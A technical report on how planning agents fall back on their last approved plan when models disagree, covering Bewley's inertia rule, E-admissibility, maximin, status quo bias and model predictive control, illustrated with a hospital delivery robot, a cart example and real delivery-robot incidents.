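# Falling back on the last approved plan, and how such plans go out of date

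## An agent that needs agreement and already has a plan

An artificial agent that plans under uncertainty often uses several models of its surroundings at once, because its data do not show which one is right. A cautious designer may let the agent adopt a new plan only if the plan looks good under every model. This guards against a plan that looks good under one mistaken model and bad under the rest. But when the models' results conflict, no new plan passes the test, and an agent halfway through an earlier plan must either stop or carry on with the last plan that passed. People who need permission to proceed can face the same problem. A pilot whose radio has failed, for example, still has a route from air traffic control but cannot get a new one.

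Take a small robot that carries blood samples through a hospital basement to the laboratory. Its software holds three models of the building, and when the robot set out, all three ranked the main corridor above every other route. Halfway along, its camera picks up a bed standing across the corridor, 40 metres ahead. On the first model a porter moves the bed within a minute. On the second the bed is waiting for repair and will stand there until evening. On the third the bed goes soon, but somebody has locked the far door of the service passage, which is the only way round. With invented figures for the minutes until the samples arrive, the options compare like this:

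| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on along the main corridor | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Turn back and take the service passage | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Stop and wait for a member of staff | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The three models are the robot's *model set*, the probability distributions over the world that an agent treats as plausible. Under the *unanimity rule*, one option can replace another only if it ranks higher on every model in the set. *Approval* means passing the test an agent applies before it adopts a plan. Here the test is unanimity, while for a train driver it may be a signaller's permission. The *last approved plan* is the most recent plan that passed, including its remaining steps. For the robot, that is the rest of the drive down the main corridor. Turning back ranks higher than that plan on only the second model. The robot has looked for a new plan and none has passed,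 a condition called *blocked replanning*.

Stopping does not pass either, because it too is better than carrying on under the second model only. But if the designer had made stopping the default, carrying on could not have displaced it, because carrying on is two minutes worse under the second model. The agent therefore keeps whichever option the designer made the *status quo*, the option that stays in force when no alternative passes. This means the designer, perhaps without noticing, settled the choice between the two fallbacks before the unanimity rule was applied. The economist Truman Bewley's inertia assumption, which keeps the current plan unless another is better under every model, is one way of making that choice openly.

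### What existing designs do without agreement

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that acts by itself only to the extent that its models agree. The agent learns to imitate the choices of a demonstrator, typically a person. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's past choices. At every step, it selects each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models that are at least as probable. The designer sets α, and a smaller α makes the selected set larger and the agent more cautious.

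For each possible action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any model in the set gives to the demonstrator's choosing it. If the models disagree, these minima add up to less than 1. The leftover is the probability that the imitator hands the choice to the demonstrator:

q = 1 − Σₐ minₘ m(a)

where m(a) is the probability that model m gives to action a. Suppose the hospital robot imitated a porter who used to steer it by remote control, and its three models gave "straight on" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, with the remainder on "turn back". The minima are 0.2 and 0.1. The robot would drive straight on with probability 0.2, turn back with probability 0.1, and ask the porter with probability 0.7.

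In the paper's worked example, a travel agent picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million candidate models of her taste. At step 1,000, the models in the set gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The model with nearly all the weight gave it 0.22, but the imitator used the lowest of these probabilities, 0.11. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Roughly three steps in eight bring a client request, so it asked on about 4% of requests.

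The theorems are much looser than that record. They show that the agent asks less often over time, but the bound grows with α⁻³, and the example sets α at 10⁻¹⁴, so the bound is too large to be useful for a run of this length. They also assume that the true demonstrator is among the models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many contexts. Without that assumption, the models can agree on something false, as the hospital robot's three models might if none of them includes a fire drill.

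The imitator has no old plan to fall back on. In the formal setting it does not need one, because the demonstrator chooses within the same time step and nothing happens until then. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes another agreement-based design, which leaves out the human. It combines several generative models, and the user assumes that some number *s* of them are safe without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws a candidate output from it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. If three models give a text probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.001, and *s* is 2, the algorithm accepts the text with probability 0.001/0.034, or about 3%. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

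The chance of an unsafe output is then at most R times the average for the *s* safest models. At R = 0 the algorithm always abstains, which Kalai and colleagues count as "safe by definition". That is fair for a program that produces text or pictures, because withholding an output leaves nothing in motion. It does not carry over to a robot in a corridor, which may already be moving when it abstains.

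### Neither fallback is safe by definition

On 15 January 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot stalled on a railway crossing in Miami. A witness told the news agency Storyful that it stood there for about 15 minutes before a train destroyed it, according to The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*. The company blamed a hardware failure, so the stop was neither chosen nor caused by conflict within a planner, but it shows that stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous. It also shows the limits of asking for help. The company told Fox Business, in *SEE IT*, that human "safety pilots" monitor the robots in real time. A courier nearby had also reported the robot's position, but the train hit it before help arrived.

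In October 2019, a robot made by Starship Technologies sat motionless on a curb cut in Pittsburgh while Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue. She needed that ramp to leave the road, and in her account, carried by NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. In a post at the time, which Food On Demand reproduced, she said the robot was waiting because it had not sensed a safe moment to cross. If she was right, a stop meant as a precaution put someone else in danger. The university paused testing the same day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019).

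Going ahead can also cause harm. In Tallinn, another Starship robot entered a crossing on a red light, a city bus braked hard, and up to nine people were hurt, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) reported. The maker said its robots had passed that junction more than 4,000 times before. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the company's chief operating officer blamed the error on darkness, a lit billboard behind the signals and a faulty light sensor. This robot misread current conditions rather than following an old plan, but in both cases a robot keeps moving on a condition that no longer holds. The long run of uneventful crossings gave no warning of the error.

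Whether the old plan is a good fallback therefore depends largely on where the agent is when replanning fails and how much of the old approval still holds. Some designs prepare a fallback before replanning fails. For example, model predictive control, which recomputes a short plan at every step, can keep a *shifted plan* in reserve. This is the previous plan with its first step removed and a safe final step added.

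### Four ways for a plan to go out of date

The bed in the corridor is the most familiar way: the world departs from the prediction. A departure that the agent notices early may be over before it matters. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that the driver will not reach for several hours. Finding out late costs something too, since a driver already in the jam has poorer ways out than one who avoided the road. Boutilier weighs the two by pricing the information. In the simplest case, checking a link in the route is worth

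Pr(failure) × (value of the plan repaired now − value of the plan repaired after running into the failure)

and the agent should check when this exceeds the cost of checking. If the bed stays, the hospital robot saves five minutes by turning back at once (9 minutes instead of 14). Suppose that the first model puts the chance of its staying at 10% and the second at 90%. A look through a ceiling camera is then worth half a minute on the first model and four and a half on the second. If the look costs two minutes, the models disagree even about whether to look. Boutilier's method needs one agreed probability of failure, and an agent with blocked replanning may not have one.

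A plan can also go out of date because the model set changes, even if the corridor stays exactly as the robot expected. A software update might add a fourth model, trained on night shifts, which predicts that staff will switch off the laboratory lift before the robot gets there. A plan that every model ranks first keeps that support when a model is removed, but can lose it when one is added. Removing a model can also end a blockage, since a rival plan then needs agreement from one fewer model. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the weights change only after steps at which the demonstrator made the choice, so the set stays fixed between queries however much the surroundings change.

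People can revise the goal or the permission. The laboratory may redirect the samples to another hospital, or the security office may withdraw the robot's right to use the lift. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes someone who has booked a train and hotel to see a Broadway musical. The person might then stop enjoying musicals, learn that the show has been postponed, or hear that a favourite artist is playing near home. Only the first changes what the person wants. Cariani also separates *reconsideration*, which reopens a question that an earlier decision had settled, from revision, which changes the plans once a different answer has been chosen. A robot whose replanning is blocked has already reconsidered but lacks an approved revision.

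Finally, the plan can run out of steps, leaving the robot with nothing to carry on doing. The robot may reach the laboratory hatch, find it shut, and have no further instructions. Or its planner may cover only the next two minutes, and those two minutes have passed. The other changes may never happen during a given trip, but any finite plan runs out if replanning stays blocked for long enough.

### Stale plans and invalid plans

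A plan can be out of date to two degrees. It is *stale* when something its approval relied on has changed, whether or not the change matters. It is *invalid* when it no longer meets the conditions its approval set. Suppose the hospital robot's approval requires 90 centimetres of clear width along the whole corridor, which was 2.4 metres wide and empty at departure. If a trolley against the wall leaves 1.2 metres, the plan is stale, but the robot can still follow it. If the trolley leaves only 60 centimetres when the robot arrives, the plan is invalid.

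The bed falls between these examples. It has certainly made the plan stale, but whether the plan is invalid depends on whether the bed will still be there when the robot arrives, and the models' predictions differ on that. An agent in this position often cannot tell whether its plan is only stale or also invalid.

The agent can at least monitor the facts that bear on its choice of plan. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) proposed that a planner record the reasons for its choices and monitor only the features of the world relevant to those reasons. Their "plan-based" monitors track what the current plan needs. If the plan is to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh and fog closes in, the plan fails. Their "alternative-based" monitors track why the planner rejected other options. Suppose it preferred Washington but ruled it out because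 of bad weather. If the weather there clears, the Pittsburgh plan still works, but the planner has a reason to reconsider. In this report's terms, the plan is invalid in the first case and stale in the second. Veloso and colleagues implemented the monitors and the plan changes they suggest, but left to later work the step in between, which is deciding whether a detected change warrants a response.

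Robot software makes a similar distinction. In *Navigation2*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, a developer proposed checking the current path about ten times a second and replanning only if an impassable obstacle had entered it or its cost had shifted substantially, rather than replanning at a fixed rate. The accompanying code library has one condition that checks whether the path is still valid, documented in ROS's *Class IsPathValidCondition*, and another, listed by Nav2, that triggers each time a set period passes. Age alone doesn't show whether a path is still valid, but a timer still works when no sensor would catch the change.

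*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) uses the words differently. It calls an approval stale if it was right when it was checked but is no longer right when it is used, which is invalidity in the sense above.

Cases of this kind can be compared, whether the agent is a robot, a train or a person, by asking what justified carrying on, what ended that justification, and what effect stopping would have had. The hospital robot's justification was that every model had ranked the main corridor first, on the understanding that the corridor would stay passable. Perhaps nothing ended that justification, if the porter comes. On the second model, it ended when somebody parked the bed, some time before the camera could detect it. According to the table, stopping would have added eight minutes on the first model and six on the third, and saved two on the second. The table does not include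 where the robot would be standing, which would matter more than the minutes if it stopped in front of a fire door.

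## Bewley's rule: keep the current plan unless every model prefers another

Truman Bewley, whose inertia assumption would keep the hospital robot in the main corridor, developed his theory at Yale in the 1980s. He was trying to explain, among other things, why wages stay rigid and why some people decline to insure against risks they find hard to judge.

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, starts from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A gamble is risky if people know its probabilities, and uncertain if they do not. Standard decision theory has little use for the difference, because it assumes *completeness*: given any two gambles, a person either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Bewley drops that assumption. He keeps most of the others, for example that preferences are transitive and that more is better. Preferences of this kind, he shows,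 correspond to a set Π of probability distributions:

the agent prefers x to y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π

Here E_π[x] is the expected value of x under the distribution π. The formula is the unanimity rule, with Π as the set of models. If Π has only one member, the formula ranks options by ordinary expected value. Adding distributions to Π can leave more pairs of options unranked.

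An unranked pair is different from a tie. If the hospital robot were indifferent between the main corridor and the service passage, making the passage one minute quicker would lead it to prefer the passage. But when the passage becomes a minute quicker on every model, it is still better than the corridor on the second model only, so the pair stays unranked. Philosophers of intention call similar options incommensurable.

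Bewley credits the mathematics to earlier writers. His contribution is the inertia assumption, under which an agent stays with the status quo when its preferences don't rank the available options.

### What counts as the status quo

Bewley gives three versions of inertia, each with a different status quo. In the strictest, the status quo is a whole plan, which Bewley calls a program. It names an action for every state the person might reach up to some final period. When something happens to which the person had given probability zero, the decision problem changes. The person then switches only if a new program has a higher expected value than the old one under every distribution in the changed problem. The old program does not have to beat any alternative to stay in force, but every action it prescribes must still be available. For the hospital robot, a program would include an action for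 each shut door, rather than just a route on a map. It would also last until the final period, whereas the robot's real plan might run out sooner.

In the second version, the person anticipates the new options, and the status quo is to leave them unused. The person uses a new option only if, when it arrives, using it is better than not using it on every distribution. Sometimes every plan that follows this rule is worse than some other plan on all distributions. Bewley proves that at least one plan following the rule avoids this if, among other conditions, the payoffs from the new options are independent of everything else at stake. This result is of little use for a mobile robot, because a detour replaces the rest of the route and so can hardly be independent of it.

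In the third version, people can't plan for everything, so they make approximate plans and drop them only when an improvement requires it, as things look at that moment. Even a rule of thumb for making plans can then serve as the status quo. Bewley thinks this is probably the version to use in applications, though he also shows that inertia can keep someone in a worse plan than necessary. In his example, a person will earn 3 units next period in a bad state and 5 in a good one, and puts the probability of the bad state between 1/6 and 1/3. Without considering insurance, this person borrows 2 units. An insurer then offers two units in the bad state for each one given up in the good state. The offer is a loss if the probability is 1/6 and a gain if it is 1/3, so the person turns it down. Yet borrowing slightly more at the start, with a plan to buy a little insurance if anyone offered it, would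 have been better at every probability in the range.

Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, asks how much planning such an agent needs. A program is *maximal* if the agent prefers no other program to it. In certain circumstances, the agent can achieve a maximal program by doing a finite calculation in each period that ignores distant future states. It would then behave much like a satisficer, who settles for an option that is good enough. The agent therefore has less need for a complete plan, but maximality alone gives no priority to the plan it already has, so it still needs inertia. The status quo is most clearly a plan over time in Part I.

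### A plan that neither model ranks first

Inertia can protect a plan that looks mediocre on every model. Suppose an agent is driving towards an obstacle and has two models of what lies on either side. With invented payoffs:

| Option | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the old plan | −1 | −1 |
| Turn left | +10 | −10 |
| Turn right | −10 | +10 |
| Stop | −2 | −0.5 |

Nothing replaces the old plan, because turning left beats it only on A, while turning right and stopping beat it only on B. If the agent instead averaged the two models with even weights, each turn would be worth 0. With any other weights, one of the turns would be worth more than 0. Some turn therefore always beats the old plan's −1 on average, so the agent is keeping a plan that is not the best choice under any weighting of the models.

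Decision theorists use two standards that give different results here. An option is *maximal* if no rival is better on every distribution, and all four options in the table meet this standard. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed the other standard, *E-admissibility*, which *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) describes as "often favoured". An option is E-admissible if there is at least one distribution on which it is at least as good as every rival, and only the two turns are. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, the distribution that supports a maximal option may differ from one rival to the next. The old plan does better than turning left under model B, and better than turning right or stopping under model A. But no single weighting of A and B makes it at least as good as both turns.

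Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use an example with the same structure in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Two of their gambles are mirror images, each paying 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and a third pays 0.4 for certain. If the probability of the first state can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the certain 0.4 is maximal but not E-admissible. They also prove that, with a closed convex set of distributions, any option that isn't E-admissible is beaten under every distribution in the set by some random mixture of the E-admissible options.

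For the driving agent, that mixture is a coin toss between left and right. It is worth 0 on both models, which is better than the old plan, and so is any toss with a chance of turning left between 45% and 55%. Bewley's formal theory allows random programs, so under his rule the toss would replace the old plan. The example therefore needs an agent that cannot randomise, or whose designer forbids it. One reason to forbid it is that, on either model, a fair coin sends the agent the wrong way half the time, for a loss of 10. Another is that the toss has to be binding, because if the coin lands on left and the agent then compares left with the old plan again, it will find that left is worse on model B.

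A third rule, *maximin*, also selects the old plan, but without using a status quo. It ranks each option by its worst expected value across the models, which here is −1 for the old plan, −2 for stopping and −10 for each turn. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Maximin selects the one bet that pays the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, which, like the old plan, is maximal but not E-admissible. Troffaes points out that narrowing the set of distributions never enlarges the set of maximal or E-admissible options, whereas maximin usually selects a single option even for an agent that knows nothing.

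### Why Bewley thinks inertia is rational

A person is rational, in Bewley's sense, if he does his best to further his own interests and values, using reason and the information he has. If those values do not rank two options, he can rationally choose either. Bewley concedes that inertia is an extra assumption that does not follow from this definition, since a person who switched to an unranked alternative could be just as rational.

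Inertia adds protection against a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves somebody worse off for certain. Suppose an agent without inertia intends to turn left. It accepts a switch to turning right for a fee of 0.1, since the two are unranked, then switches back for another 0.1. It is turning left again, but has lost 0.2 on both models. Under inertia, each accepted choice becomes the new status quo, and the agent accepts only changes that are better on every model, so a series of changes cannot lead back to a worse version of the starting point. Bewley adds that if the agent foresaw the offers, the requirement that no other plan dominate its own would also rule out the pump.

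This shows that an agent can follow the rule without being exploited, but not that the old plan is any good. The rule also leaves a choice open when more than one alternative beats the status quo on every model, as *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, observes.

### Waiting for the last model

So far the payoffs have been constant. Suppose instead that the value of carrying on falls by 0.5 at each step under both models, perhaps because the gap ahead is narrowing, while the values of the turns and of stopping stay the same. The agent checks again at every step.

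| Step | Old plan, both models | Stop, model A | Stop, model B | Models that prefer stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | B |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | B |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | B (tie on A) |
| 3 | −2.5 | −2 | −0.5 | A and B |

From step 0, stopping is better than carrying on under model B, but the agent carries on until step 3. If stopping is the status quo instead, the agent stops at step 0. Carrying on is worse under B, and each turn is worth −10 under one of the models, so no alternative is better than stopping under both. The models, payoffs and unanimity rule are the same in both runs, so the three extra steps come entirely from the designer's choice of default.

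Maximin does not depend on the default in this way. An agent using it would carry on until step 3 under either default, because −1 is a better worst case than −2 at the start and −2.5 is a worse one at the end. The inertial agent changes course at the same step, but this is a coincidence that arises because the old plan has the same payoff on both models. The comparison shows that the default matters because the agent's preferences have gaps, and that a rule which fills the gaps removes the default's influence. However, maximin ranks plans only by their worst case, and Troffaes notes that Seidenfeld has argued against it for sequential decisions.

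The length of the delay depends on the model that is kindest to the old plan. If carrying on loses r per step and stopping loses nothing, stopping wins at the first step t for which

r × t > the largest lead that any model gives the old plan over stopping

The largest lead here is 1, on model A, so t must be greater than 2. If we add a third model on which stopping is worth −4 and the old plan still starts at −1, the largest lead becomes 3 and the agent carries on until step 7. Adding a model can lengthen the wait but never shorten it. So when the old plan is the status quo, a designer who adds models out of caution can make the agent slower to stop.

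Evidence does not shorten the wait either, unless it removes a model from the set or changes what a model predicts. An agent that averaged its models and could only carry on or stop would stop at step 0 if it gave model A a weight below one third. The inertial agent could give A a weight of 1% and still carry on to step 3. The threshold for dropping a model, such as α in the imitation design by Cohen and colleagues, is therefore important.

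In the table, stopping is worth as much at step 3 as at step 0, but when a vehicle delays braking, stopping usually becomes less valuable. If stopping loses 0.25 per step, it does not beat the old plan on both models until step 5, when it is worth −1.75 on model B instead of −0.5. If stopping loses 0.5 per step, as the old plan does, the old plan's lead on model A stays at 1 and the agent never stops. It carries on even though both models forecast a worse result at every step, because the rule compares the options with each other and sets no minimum for any of them.

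### Is this status quo bias?

An agent whose choice changes with the default resembles the people in some well-known experiments. In the usual design, as Nebel (2015) describes it in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, some subjects choose from a set of options with no default, and others choose from the same set with one option marked as the status quo. Subjects choose an option more often when it is marked this way. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found the effect even for the colour of a new car, where the default was arbitrary.

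Nebel defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer something because it is the status quo. Strictly, Bewley's agent does not have this bias, since it has no preference between carrying on and stopping. But this is a weak defence of a machine that follows Bewley's rule, because the machine still acts just as a biased one would.

A test that Nebel takes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord is harder to evade. Someone who opposes a change in one direction and also opposes the same change in the opposite direction owes an explanation of why the present position is better than either. The driving agent refuses to steer left or right, but its designer cannot claim that going straight is best, because under each model one of the turns scores 11 points higher. The designer can reply that nobody knows which turn is the good one, and Nebel does count uncertainty among the ordinary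 reasons for staying put, along with the burdens of switching and deliberating. This reply explains why the agent refuses each turn, but not why it should refuse the coin toss, which scores higher than going straight under both models. A designer who forbids the toss has to defend that separately.

Nebel himself defends the bias differently, by borrowing the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. On this view, having other children would not compensate a parent whose children died. The principle may well justify some attachment to the status quo, but a robot's old route down a corridor is not valuable for its own sake. It seems more like the British practice of driving on the left. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right at no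 cost, and says many people would see no reason to keep to the left merely because it is current practice.

Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, offer a defence that fits plans better. Their decision-maker holds several theories, including one that the current choice is the best available. She keeps the status quo as long as no rival theory makes the observed data more likely than that one does. In a more general version, a rival must make the data more likely by some margin. A person who likes her country might treat one hate crime there as an aberration but emigrate after ten. The account also makes predictions that observers could refute. For example, if some news leads a person to abandon the status quo, more news of the same type should never lead her back to it.

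This defence does not cover the driving agent, since the old plan is not the best option under either of its models. It might cover the hospital robot, because the main corridor is the quickest option under the first and third models. But it would stop applying sooner than Bewley's rule. Each minute the bed stays in the corridor is evidence for the second model, under which nobody will move it until evening. Once that model fits the data best, the robot no longer has Gilboa and Wang's reason to keep its plan. Under Bewley's rule, it keeps the plan as long as either of the other models stays in the set and the corridor is still the best option under it.

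Gilboa and Wang also argue that a default can be evidence. An employee who accepts the standard pension contribution may reasonably assume that whoever designed the form chose what suits most staff. Similarly, if an engineer makes stopping the robot's default because she knows that the corridor is wide and has no fire doors, the default reflects her knowledge. If the robot stops only because its software sends a speed of zero whenever the planner returns nothing, the default carries no such information.

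## Model predictive control: carrying on with the rest of the previous solution

Under Bewley's rule, an agent keeps its old plan because no alternative has beaten it, which doesn't show that the plan is good. Control engineers can sometimes give a stronger reason for carrying on. In *model predictive control* (MPC), a designer can prove that if a plan met every requirement when the controller adopted it, the rest of that plan, with one step added at the end, still meets them all. But the proof depends on assumptions about the world, and an agent whose models have just begun to conflict has some reason to doubt those assumptions.

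### The control loop

*Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) describes MPC as a feedback controller built by repeatedly solving open-loop problems. An *open-loop* plan is a list of inputs, such as accelerations, to apply in order without using new measurements. At each step, the controller measures the machine's state and computes the best list for the next n steps, where n is the *horizon*. It applies the first input, then repeats the process.

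The controller may use a plan only if it is *feasible*, meaning that every input is within the machine's limits, every predicted state satisfies the constraints (such as avoiding collisions), and the last predicted state lies in a *terminal set*, a region in which the controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A solver looks for the feasible plan with the lowest cost. Unlike Bewley's rule, feasibility sets a minimum standard that a plan must meet however bad the alternatives are.

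Models may also differ less on which plans are feasible than on how to rank them. The hospital robot's three models differ on which route is quicker, but all give the same current position for the bed. Driving on for 30 metres and stopping short of the bed is feasible under all three, so an MPC controller using them would still have a plan, though perhaps not the quickest one.

A simpler machine is enough to show how the old plan helps. A cart runs on a straight track towards a wall at 10 metres. At each step its position p grows by its speed v, and the speed changes by the input u:

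p⁺ = p + v,  v⁺ = v + u,  with u between −1 and 1

The cart starts at p = 4 with v = 2, and the horizon is three steps. The inputs (0, −1, −1) take it to 6, then 8, then 9, where it stops. The controller applies the 0, and the cart reaches 6 with v still 2. The controller now needs a new three-step plan, which it can make without searching. It drops the input it has used, keeps the two −1s, and adds a 0 to hold the cart still. The resulting shifted plan, (−1, −1, 0), takes the cart to 8 and then 9, and leaves it there.

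### Why a feasible plan always remains

*Recursive feasibility* is the property that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. What worked for the cart works in general under five assumptions:

1. The model is exact. If the controller applies input u in state x, the next state is the one the model predicts, and the controller measures it correctly.
2. The constraints have not changed since the controller adopted the plan, or have changed only in ways that still permit the rest of the planned path.
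3. Every state in the terminal set satisfies the constraints.
4. From every state in the terminal set, some permitted input keeps the machine in the terminal set.
5. A feasible plan existed at the start.

Suppose the current plan is the list of inputs u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, and the model predicts that they will take the machine from x₀ through x₁, x₂ and so on to xₙ. The controller applies u₀. By assumption 1, the machine arrives at x₁.

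From x₁, the remaining inputs u₁ to uₙ₋₁ lead along the same path as before to xₙ. These inputs were within the machine's limits when the controller adopted the plan, and by assumption 2 the states along the path are still permitted.

That leaves one input to find. The old plan was feasible, so xₙ lies in the terminal set. Assumption 4 gives a permitted input u⁺ that takes the machine from xₙ to another state in the terminal set, and this state satisfies the constraints by assumption 3. The list u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, u⁺ is therefore a feasible plan from x₁. The same argument applies at every later step, and assumption 5 provides the first plan.

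For the cart, the terminal set is standing still anywhere short of the wall, and u⁺ is 0. Plans for automated vehicles often end at a standstill too, but the terminal set doesn't have to be a standstill. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) describes a mobile robot that follows a moving reference path. Its terminal set is a zone that travels with the reference, and a simple feedback rule keeps the robot inside it. The designer has to make the zone larger than a single point, or the solver may find no plan that ends there. The zone also can't be larger than the clearance the reference path keeps from obstacles and from the robot's own limits, or a robot inside it could break a constraint.

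The added input also keeps the plan from running out of steps. A shifted plan is feasible, so the controller can keep shifting it indefinitely. Benders and colleagues point out that, if the assumptions hold, solving the problem once and shifting from then on would be enough.

### "Feasibility implies stability"

A controller that only ever shifted its first plan would stay within the constraints, and in 1999 Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings showed that it would also reach its target. Benders and colleagues sum up this result as "feasibility implies stability", where stability means that the system settles at its target and stays there.

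The argument is about cost. Each step of a plan has a cost that depends on how far the machine is from its target and how hard it is working. The plan's last state has a *terminal cost*, which stands in for everything after the horizon. The designer chooses the terminal cost so that one more step inside the terminal set always lowers it by at least the cost of that step. Shifting a plan removes the first step's cost, and the step added at the end is already paid for by the drop in terminal cost. So:

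cost of the shifted plan ≤ cost of the old plan − cost of the step just taken

Suppose the cart's cost at each step is the square of its speed, and the terminal cost is zero at rest. The original plan has speeds 2, 2 and 1, so its total cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The shifted plan has speeds 2, 1 and 0, so its total cost is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The next two shifted plans have total costs of 1 and 0, and the cart comes to rest without the solver running again.

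The solver therefore doesn't need to find the best plan. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, start the solver from the shifted plan and ask for a feasible plan whose cost is no higher. If the solver finds no improvement in time, it can return the plan it started with. Close to the target, however, the cost of any plan it returns must also be no higher than the terminal cost of the current state. This condition makes the inputs shrink towards zero as the machine approaches its target.

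This kind of stability doesn't mean anyone still wants the cart at 9 metres. If the target changes, an ordinary MPC controller can lose feasibility, because its terminal set is built around the old target. *Safe Exploration and Escape Local Minima with Model Predictive Control* (Soloperto, Mesbah and Allgöwer, 2022) describes a known remedy. The solver picks an intermediate target that the machine can reach and hold, with a penalty for its distance from the real target. A change in the real target then affects the old plan's value but not its feasibility. If the laboratory redirected the blood samples to another hospital, a robot with this design would still have a safe plan, but the plan would be of little use.

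### Margins for disturbances

Assumption 1 never holds exactly for a real machine. *Robust* MPC instead assumes only that the errors stay within known bounds, and it makes the planner keep a margin from each constraint to absorb them.

Suppose the cart's wheels can slip, carrying it up to 0.2 metres too far on each step in which it moves. The controller then plans as if the wall were closer, at 9.8 metres after one moving step, 9.6 after two and 9.4 after three. The original plan stays within these limits, since it reaches 6, 8 and 9. If the cart slips by the full 0.2 metres on the first step, it arrives at 6.2, and the shifted plan takes it to 8.2 and then 9.2. Only two moving steps remain, so the limit at the end is now 9.6 instead of 9.4, and the plan is still acceptable. Each completed step relaxes the final limit by 0.2 metres, which is enough to cover the largest possible slip on that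 step.

Margins like these grow with the horizon if errors simply add up. Leister and Koeln (2024), in *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems*, keep them smaller by correcting errors along the way. When their controller follows a stored plan, it applies

planned input + K × (measured state − planned state)

where K is a matrix that sets how strongly the controller pulls the machine back towards the plan. The planner computes how far the machine could stray despite these corrections and tightens every constraint by that amount. If the corrections work poorly, the margins can grow until no plan fits between them.

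At each step, the controller tries up to 20 times to find a new plan that satisfies the tightened constraints. If it fails, it follows the last plan that satisfied them, with corrections. Leister and Koeln prove that if the controller starts with such a plan and the disturbances stay within their bounds, the machine never breaks a constraint, even if the solver never succeeds again.

They tested this on a simulated aircraft fuel system, in which the fuel carries heat away from the aircraft's equipment and must not get too hot. One heat source could deviate from its forecast by up to 27.5 kilowatts, half its nominal value. An MPC controller without margins let the fuel exceed its temperature limit within 400 seconds. The robust controller kept to the limits throughout the 10,000-second run, and Leister and Koeln also imposed the fallback deliberately to see what it cost. The cost mainly reflects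 cooling effort and abrupt changes of input, relative to another version of the same controller:

| How the controller ran | Normalised cost |
|---|---|
| New plans, fallback not imposed | 1.002 |
| Fallback on and off in turn, 500 seconds each | 1.008 |
| Fallback only | 1.520 |

Relying on an old plan for several minutes at a time barely raised the cost, while relying on it throughout raised the cost by about half. The plan's age doesn't account for all of that larger increase. With the fallback alone, the controller followed its initial plan for the whole run, and Leister and Koeln had asked the solver only for an acceptable initial plan, not a low-cost one. In the alternating run, the fallback generally continued an optimised plan from one step earlier. Following an optimised plan to the end might have given a cost much lower than 1.520, but they don't report that case. They also tested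 only one simulated system, with disturbances that stayed within the bounds the controller had assumed.

The guarantee no longer holds outside those bounds. Pannocchia and colleagues prove that some MPC controllers tolerate small disturbances without any margins, but Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) note in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* that other forms of MPC have no guaranteed robustness. Pannocchia and colleagues add that even a robust design needs a way to handle infeasibility while the machine is running, because nobody can guarantee that real disturbances will stay within the designer's bounds.

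### When the wall turns out to be closer

Suppose a new model places the wall at 8.5 metres instead of 10. The margin for wheel slip is too small to cover the 1.5-metre difference, since it allows for at most 0.6 metres over three steps.

The important quantity is the cart's stopping distance. If the cart brakes as hard as it can from a whole-number speed v, it travels v + (v − 1) + … + 1 metres, which is v(v + 1)/2. At speed 2, that is 3 metres. The table shows the cart's progress along its approved plan.

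| Step | Position | Speed | Inputs left in the plan | Where full braking would stop the cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0, −1, −1 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | −1, −1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | none | 9 |

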